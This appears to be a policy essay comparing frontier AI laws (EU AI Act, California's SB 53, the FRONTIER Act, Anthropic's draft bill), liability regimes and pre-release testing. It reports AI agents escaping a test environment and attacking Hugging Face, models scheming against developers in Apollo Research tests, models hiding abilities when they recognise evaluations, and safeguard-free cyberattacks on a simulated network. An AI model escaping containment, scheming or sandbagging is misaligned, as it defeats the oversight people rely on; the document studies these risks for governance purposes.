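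The EU AI Act requires more than California's SB 53. A European regulator can object that a company's safeguards are inadequate, whereas in California the main question is whether the company did what it promised. The European Commission can also impose much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

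| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Extra test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
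| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due in August 2026. Some would instead take effect in December 2027 and others in August 2028. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

### What the laws have achieved so far

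The clearest effect of SB 53 is that the largest companies must now publish a safety framework. Anthropic, for example, released a compliance framework shortly before the law took effect. But the legislature had found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough, so the law mostly turned an existing practice into a requirement. The requirement still matters because a company under pressure from competitors can drop a voluntary practice at any time.

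Compliance with California's SB 53 should be cheap for these companies because the law lets a developer put the required information in a system card, the technical document that most leading companies already publish with a new model. The larger cost probably comes from following several laws with different deadlines and definitions. A company with users in California, New York and Europe will have to organise its incident reporting around the shortest deadline that applies.

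Disclosure remains poor in the areas where outsiders most need it. In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic scorecard of how much developers reveal, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100. The average was 58 the year before, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of their criteria. The index found companies especially secretive about training data, training compute and what happens after a model's release, none of which SB 53 requires them to publish. In Europe, much of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers rather than the public.

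California's first large enforcement case involving frontier AI rests mainly on laws far older than SB 53. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the state sued in November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and OpenAI responds that it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

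SB 53 may be a poor fit for such a case because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A cyberattack counts if it causes more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent could therefore break into another company's computers for days without clearly triggering a duty to report it. Most of the 80 incidents may have been minor, but regulators need to hear about minor incidents to prevent serious ones.

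The case partly supports Thierer's argument that existing law can handle much of the problem. It also shows the argument's limits, because the attorney general could sue only after an attack had happened and has had trouble finding out about the other attacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so its enforcement record is too short to judge.

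### Models that fall below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. This should worry anyone who relies on these thresholds. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credits better algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

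SB 53 counts any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer applies after the original training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes this later training. Most of the company's 2026 models therefore seem to fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

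California counts the computation for each of a developer's models separately, so a company could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each, nine times the threshold in total, without becoming a frontier developer. The EU also counts each model separately, but the Commission's guidelines treat a large pretraining run and all of the same developer's later work on the resulting model as one continuous process. Under the guidelines, the count also includes computation used to create synthetic training data.

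SB 53 probably applies to at least some of Anthropic's models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer and needs a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. The duties to publish a report at release and to report incidents also apply only to those models. SB 53 encourages Anthropic to report incidents involving its other Claude models but does not require it. The law also protects employees of a frontier developer who warn of catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models, whatever their size.

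The practical loss is small as long as Anthropic publishes safety information about its models anyway, but it would be much larger for a company with the same algorithms that preferred to disclose nothing.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the EU's strictest duties but to none of California's reporting duties. DeepSeek-R1 is below both thresholds, though the European Commission could still designate it as subject to the EU's strictest duties. If efficiency improves each year as much as Scher and colleagues assumed, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

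Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, causes a related problem. The small model can gain much of the large one's skill, but SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to count the computation that went into the large one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

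Other critics think the thresholds are too low. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that it would burden small companies. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's figure, published four days later, undermines this comparison, because if models near the frontier use less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is less than ten times below them.

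Sacks is right, though, that more models will cross the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. A fixed threshold can thus cover hundreds of unremarkable models while missing a few dangerous ones that took little compute to train.

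Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a manageable 14 to 16 models a year. Its serious flaw is that a model that can help a novice make a pathogen could fall out of coverage once somebody else trains a much larger one, despite being just as dangerous.

A better approach would be to lower the compute threshold and use a second test to spare small companies. California already has such a test in its $500 million revenue rule, but revenue is an odd measure of danger, since a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would avoid the heaviest duties. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed basing regulation on the developer as a whole, for instance on how much it spends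 on AI research. This would cover all of a large developer's models, including the efficient ones, but would still miss a small group that copied the leaders' methods.

Any test based on computation also has to rely on the developer's own records. Kaplan wrote that outsiders' estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator who trusted them could have thought that SB 53 covered models it did not. Under the statute, California's Department of Technology must favour definitions that people outside the company can check. Without access to the data centre or its logs, outsiders mostly have to guess at training compute, even though it was supposed to be the easiest thing to check.

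### Whether the law is obsolete on arrival

Critics of AI regulation often argue that lawmakers are too slow to keep up with the technology, and they can point to the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, with stricter rules in sensitive areas such as education and policing. ChatGPT, which could be used for almost anything, arrived in late 2022, while the proposal was still under negotiation. Lawmakers then had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

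California's bill moved much faster, going from introduction to signature in under nine months and taking effect three months later. Even so, before the end of its first year, the law no longer covered most new models from one of the companies it was meant to regulate.

The objection is strong against numerical thresholds but much weaker against the duties themselves. A requirement to write a safety plan, follow it, report accidents and tell the truth about risks does not depend on how anyone trains a model, so it would make as much sense for a new kind of AI as for today's language models. A number is also the easiest part of a law to change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, although it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can amend its threshold itself through secondary legislation.

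Obsolescence therefore seems to be a good reason to make laws easy to amend, rather than to have none. The harder problem is that a disclosure law can work as intended and still leave the danger in place. Under SB 53, a developer could honestly report that it does not know how to control its next model and still release it. Powers to block a release and liability for harm go further, but they fall under other laws.

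### Rules for uses or rules for models

There are good arguments for Ng and LeCun's view that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. The same model can help one person write a poem and another reject job applicants because of their race, and only the second use needs regulation. An employer that uses AI in hiring also knows far more about the applicants and the job than the company that trained the model does. Rules that apply only to models above a compute threshold would not cover a small credit-scoring system, even if it were biased.

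Regulating uses is not cheap or easy, however. In 2021 the Commission estimated that its rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. Far more companies would have to pay it than will ever train a frontier model.

Colorado's experience is also discouraging, because it shows that rules on uses of AI can face the same delays and lawsuits as rules on models. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, and in 2026 it replaced the law with a lighter one. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued, and in April a judge barred the state from acting on alleged violations while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. In June the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold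 and that the attorney general would have to write rules before it could begin. Older laws against discrimination continued to apply.

Regulating only uses is especially inadequate for catastrophic risks, because someone planning an attack with a biological weapon is already breaking the law and will not file a risk assessment. The developer is the only party that can test the model in advance and add safeguards. The Hugging Face attack involved no outside user, because OpenAI was still testing the models. A law that applied only once a customer used a product would not have covered that testing.

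Whether to regulate uses or models depends on the harm. Rules on uses suit discrimination, surveillance and most fraud, where the user makes the harmful decision, while rules on models suit dangers that arise in development or that a criminal user would hide. The AI Act contains both kinds of rules, as does a law that Connecticut passed in May 2026, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and sets rules for businesses.

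Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks this argument misses the main defect. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, he responds to former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's call to pause the Act. Schrepel shares Draghi's worry about rigid rules but argues that a delay only postpones them. He notes that lawmakers began with rules on uses, added rules on models when ChatGPT appeared, and could easily find that the next technology fits neither. He wants a law that requires the collection of machine-readable data on its own effects and specifies in advance which results would force a revision. These triggers might include the number of reported incidents or compliance costs for small companies.

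This is more useful than the usual call for flexible regulation because it specifies what would make lawmakers act. At present they have yearly reviews, and Schrepel considers the Commission's powers to make technical changes too slow and too political. A numerical trigger would make it harder to ignore evidence that a rule had failed or that its burdens outweighed its benefits.

Companies would supply most of the data, and they have a reason to exaggerate their costs and report as few incidents as possible. Under a definition like California's, they could legally leave out many serious incidents. A trigger based on incident reports would then fail to activate when it was needed. A trigger based on compute might work better. California could require large developers to disclose privately how much computation each new model used, and lower the threshold automatically whenever most of their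 models fell below it. Without such a requirement, the state had to wait for Kaplan to volunteer the information.

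## Laws that can block a model or make its developer pay

Approval laws let a public authority decide whether a model is released, or at least overrule the developer's decision. Liability laws, like disclosure laws, leave that decision with the developer, but they make the developer pay for the harm that follows. Approval and liability laws are both much older than AI, so lawmakers can borrow from the rules for aviation, medicine and nuclear power.

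### Licences and vetoes

A company that needs a licence may not act until an authority agrees. The company has to supply the evidence, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the authority refuses the licence. Where the authority has only a veto, the company may go ahead unless the authority objects, so it can proceed when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about new AI models is often inconclusive, so a strict licence could turn into a pause that nobody voted for, and a weak veto could let every model through.

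American drug regulation uses both. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must notify the Food and Drug Administration, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company needs the agency's approval, and must show through trials that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Requiring approval only before sale makes sense when selling a product exposes far more people to it than testing does. This suits AI less well, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Developers might therefore need a regulator's approval before they train a model or use it internally.

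Aviation shows how demanding a licence can be. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show that any failure likely to cause a crash is extremely improbable, which American guidance puts at about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can calculate such small probabilities because they know how often components fail. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, for example, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

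Even this system failed when the regulator relied too heavily on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the agency then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

China already runs an approval system for AI. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots. The company tests the model and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and theft of business secrets. The tester asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The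 model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

China's experience suggests that a country can require licences for AI models without stopping its industry. But China's pass marks are workable because officials mainly judge text, which they can read. A model could score well and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. The rules also exempt systems that a company develops and uses but doesn't offer to the public, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during a test. Officials also use the same power to block both fraud and political dissent, which is a good reason for a democracy to define narrowly what its regulator may block.

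### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main frontier AI bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", though developers would not need permission to train or release a model. The bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe as California's SB 53.

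In an emergency, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could issue it without warning the developer if there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

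In the first weeks, before the order became final, a company could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. After that, a court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it through distillation.

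The bill would require the largest developers to hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. These developers are companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the evaluator could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

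Anthropic had been circulating a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and that no other agency or official could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result.

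The critics mainly complained that this would make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

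| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered, but self-certified |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| What the government must show | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk, which the court judges afresh |
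| First order lasts | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| State laws displaced | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Much the same, plus state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Both bills would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, but leave states free to protect children and enforce civil rights. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department write new requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for evaluators. Hashim objected that Anthropic's draft never allows the department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Under that draft, with the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

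Anthropic had reason to distrust officials after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its Fable model in 2026. In practice, the controls forced the company to withdraw public access. LawAI called this "a de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to replace it with a proper statute. After that experience, Anthropic might well want a judge to see the evidence first. But the FRONTIER Act would already address part of the problem by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

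The leaked draft also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier position. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described a framework in which the company sought this power for governments. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like in law.

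Anthropic's draft has an important advantage in coverage. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, although Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that it also has a $500 million revenue test. The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Secretary could issue an emergency order against those models only if they derived from a larger one already under an order. Worse, the Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with stronger provisions on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

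A sensible compromise would combine the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and emergency orders with a lower threshold that officials could adjust up or down. There is no sign that such a law will pass soon. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Deciding what is safe enough

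The FRONTIER Act's approval standard is similar to the one for medicines. Evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. For example, if a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the model would pass as long as the chance of disaster was below 2%. An evaluator would then need to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and no existing test can do that for an event that has never happened. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

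The test for emergency orders is vague in a different way, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". That might cover a danger that exists today but may not cause harm for years, but a developer's lawyers would surely argue that the disaster itself has to be close.

Supporters of licensing can reply that regulators have often started with crude standards. The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, long before anyone could calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and investigators improved the rules after crashes. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the worst AI accidents may leave no one able to improve the rules.

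A better reply is that an authority can require particular safeguards and check whether they work, without certifying that a model is safe in general. It could, for example, hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights or get an agent out of its test environment. A company that failed would have to fix the fault before continuing. These checks would prevent some failures that officials know how to recognise, but they would not prove that an unfamiliar model was harmless.

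If a developer cannot show that its model is controllable and the authority cannot show that it is uncontrollable, a licensing requirement keeps the model off the market, while a veto system allows its release. Someone who expects advanced AI to be as dangerous as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does should prefer licensing. For a modest improvement on a familiar model, a veto is probably enough, and much cheaper.

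Critics also fear that approval will entrench the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and evaluators. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to address this by linking the duties to a company's spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill "allows smaller innovators to spend their time building new technologies". This is a good answer for the outside evaluations, which a company needs only after it has spent $10 billion. Even a $50 million assessment would cost 0.5% of that. But a small company that trained a frontier model would still have to publish a report on it and disclose incidents, and the Secretary could suspend it.

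Entrenchment would be a greater danger under a licence for training, because established companies could keep selling their approved models while a newcomer waited. They could also lobby for requirements that suited their methods. Independent appeals and deadlines for decisions would reduce this advantage. Banning evaluators from having financial ties to the industry would also help, but it would leave fewer qualified evaluators.

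### Making developers pay

Under liability law, regulators don't have to decide in advance which models are safe enough. The developer decides and pays if it is wrong, though how much it pays depends on the liability rule.

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 4% chance of occurring in a given year. For $50 million, the developer can install filters that cut the chance to 2%. For another $60 million, it can build stronger containment that cuts the chance to 1%. The filters avoid $200 million of expected damage and the containment avoids another $100 million, so society gains if the developer buys both.

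Under negligence, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. If the court expects filters because every competitor has them, but does not expect newer containment measures, the developer will spend $50 million on filters alone and owe nothing if an accident happens anyway. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the damage however careful it was. It will then spend another $60 million on containment, because this reduces its expected compensation by $100 million, bringing its safety budget to $110 million.

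That assumes the developer could pay $10 billion. A developer worth only $3 billion cannot lose more than that, so containment saves it $30 million and is no longer worth buying. Its safety budget falls back to $50 million. Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer must carry $10 billion of cover and the insurer charges the expected loss, containment halves the premium from $200 million to $100 million, and the developer again has a reason to buy it. This works only if the insurer checks the containment and lowers the premium for it, because charging every AI company the same would remove the incentive.

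Carvão's warning about social media concerns what happens without any of these rules. He is referring to the liability shield in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The shield helped small websites survive, but Carvão concludes that it also removed the incentive to build safer products, and that AI law should not do the same. Congress has argued about section 230 for years and changed it little, which suggests that this kind of protection is much easier to grant than to withdraw.

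Section 230 does not fit chatbots well, because it protects information that somebody else provides, whereas a company's own model composes the chatbot's answers. But lawmakers could create new protections from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the case involved death or serious injury and the plaintiff could prove wilful misconduct. This might persuade more firms to take on this risky work, but the main penalty for careless work would then be the possible loss of a licence.

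### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, filed on 16 November 2026, will test how far older laws apply to a developer's internal testing. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

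The second part of the case is about deception. OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control while, according to the state, it was breaking its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. California cities and counties used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. The doctrine suits AI in one respect, because a court can order a defendant to remove a continuing danger before it hurts anyone else.

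The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations. At $2,500 per violation, the fines would total only $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. They would be far larger if it counted every misled customer. The court's orders probably matter more than the fines because they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

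OpenAI defends its response to the attack and also objects to being the only target. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This argument could help in a negligence case, where common practice often influences what judges consider reasonable. It is a much weaker argument against regulation, because it suggests that every major lab needs supervision.

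The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't block such a suit, since it preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. It would also require developers to report a loss of control even when it causes no death or injury, which California's SB 53 does not require. Anthropic's draft could be a bigger obstacle because it would bar state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk, which might prevent a judge from halting dangerous tests.

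Other cases concern more familiar harms. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over alleged harm to consumers. OpenAI also faces suits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to users' delusions, suicides or violent crimes. These cases involve identifiable victims and losses that a large company can pay for, so liability is much more likely to work as intended.

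### Losses that no company can cover

Liability applies after harm has occurred, but its defenders argue that companies will change their behaviour in advance if they expect to pay, as the numerical example assumes. Companies will expect to pay only if they believe victims can prove their case. Someone defrauded with a cloned voice may never learn which model produced it, and a developer may hold the only records of what its agents did. Courts could help by presuming that a developer was at fault if it did not keep adequate records.

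A harder problem is that a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. Shareholders of a $100 billion developer lose the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so liability gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

The nuclear industry offers a partial solution. Since 1957, American reactor operators have had to carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total cover to around $16 billion and gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the law caps what operators owe, so victims or the public would bear part of the cost of a very large accident. AI companies might demand a similar cap, which would weaken their incentive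 to prevent the largest accidents.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another answer, which is for courts to impose punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on how much worse things might have been. Suppose that careless testing has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1-in-10 chance of causing a minor break-in. Charging $10 billion after a break-in would make the developer expect to pay $1 billion before any disaster happened. However, juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would rule out charging billions for an attack that did a few million dollars of damage.

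Liability cannot replace the power to stop a model when the potential losses are largest. Insurance can still help with smaller losses, particularly if insurers refuse to cover developers with poor containment. But insurers have no history of catastrophic AI accidents to set prices from, so, much like a licensing agency, they would have to rely on tests of what a model can do and inspections of its developer.

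## Testing models and auditing their developers

Licensing agencies and insurers need to know what a model can do before it does any damage. Most of the evidence comes from tests that developers and a few outside groups run before release. Testers have become fairly good at finding dangerous abilities but are much worse at showing that a model lacks them. The public often cannot check what a tester saw inside a company.

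### How a pre-release test works

Testers start by choosing a harm, such as a novice making a pathogen or a criminal breaking into a power company, and work out which steps it would require. They then turn some of those steps into tasks with a clear result. For example, a model might have to find the mistake in a biology lab procedure or take over a computer on a practice network.

The testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses to write attack code will score zero even if it could write it well, so testers often switch off its safeguards. They also give it software tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts. These choices can greatly change the result. For example, a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and an attacker may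 need only one success.

Elicitation takes time, and developers in a hurry may not allow enough. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting higher scores to be possible "with more elicitation effort".

Finally, the developer needs to set a threshold and decide what it will do if a model crosses it. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. It is best to make these decisions before the test, because a company that sets the threshold after seeing the score can usually find a reason to release the model.

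Testers also examine alignment by putting a model in a situation where misconduct would help it reach a goal. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI systems, tested six frontier models this way. *Scheming research* reports that several were capable of scheming against their developers or users when the testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model.

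### The Zero Energy result

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published one of the clearest capability results so far on 1 December 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an attack on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier practice networks contained a weakness planted for models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted weakness and followed many of the usual recommendations for defence. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

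| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen before on its practice networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an easier network. The AI Security Institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts.

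Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the product customers use. No security staff were defending the network, and a team that noticed an intruder during those 15 hours could have cut off its access. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test therefore does not show that a ChatGPT subscriber could break into a well-defended company for $168.

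It does show that the ability is reliable under these conditions. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. A thief who stole the model's weights could remove the safeguards as the institute did, so public safety now depends heavily on OpenAI's filters and its protection of the weights.

GPT-6 Astra did less well on other tests. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, or 38%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but it falls well short of the model's results on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in every completed run. Someone who saw only one of these results could easily misjudge the model.

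The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and its results became public about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical", and the institute's results support that rating. The institute has no power to block a release, so the developer decides whether to release a model, even when the results are very alarming.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

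If a model breaks into a network during a test, the test shows that it can break into that network. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have used poor tools or given it too little time, or the model may have held back.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the chance to about 97%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 29%. If the model often recognises the test and hides its ability, the detection rate might drop to 20%. A negative result would then lower the chance only to about 45%, so the testers would learn almost nothing from it.

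Models can recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

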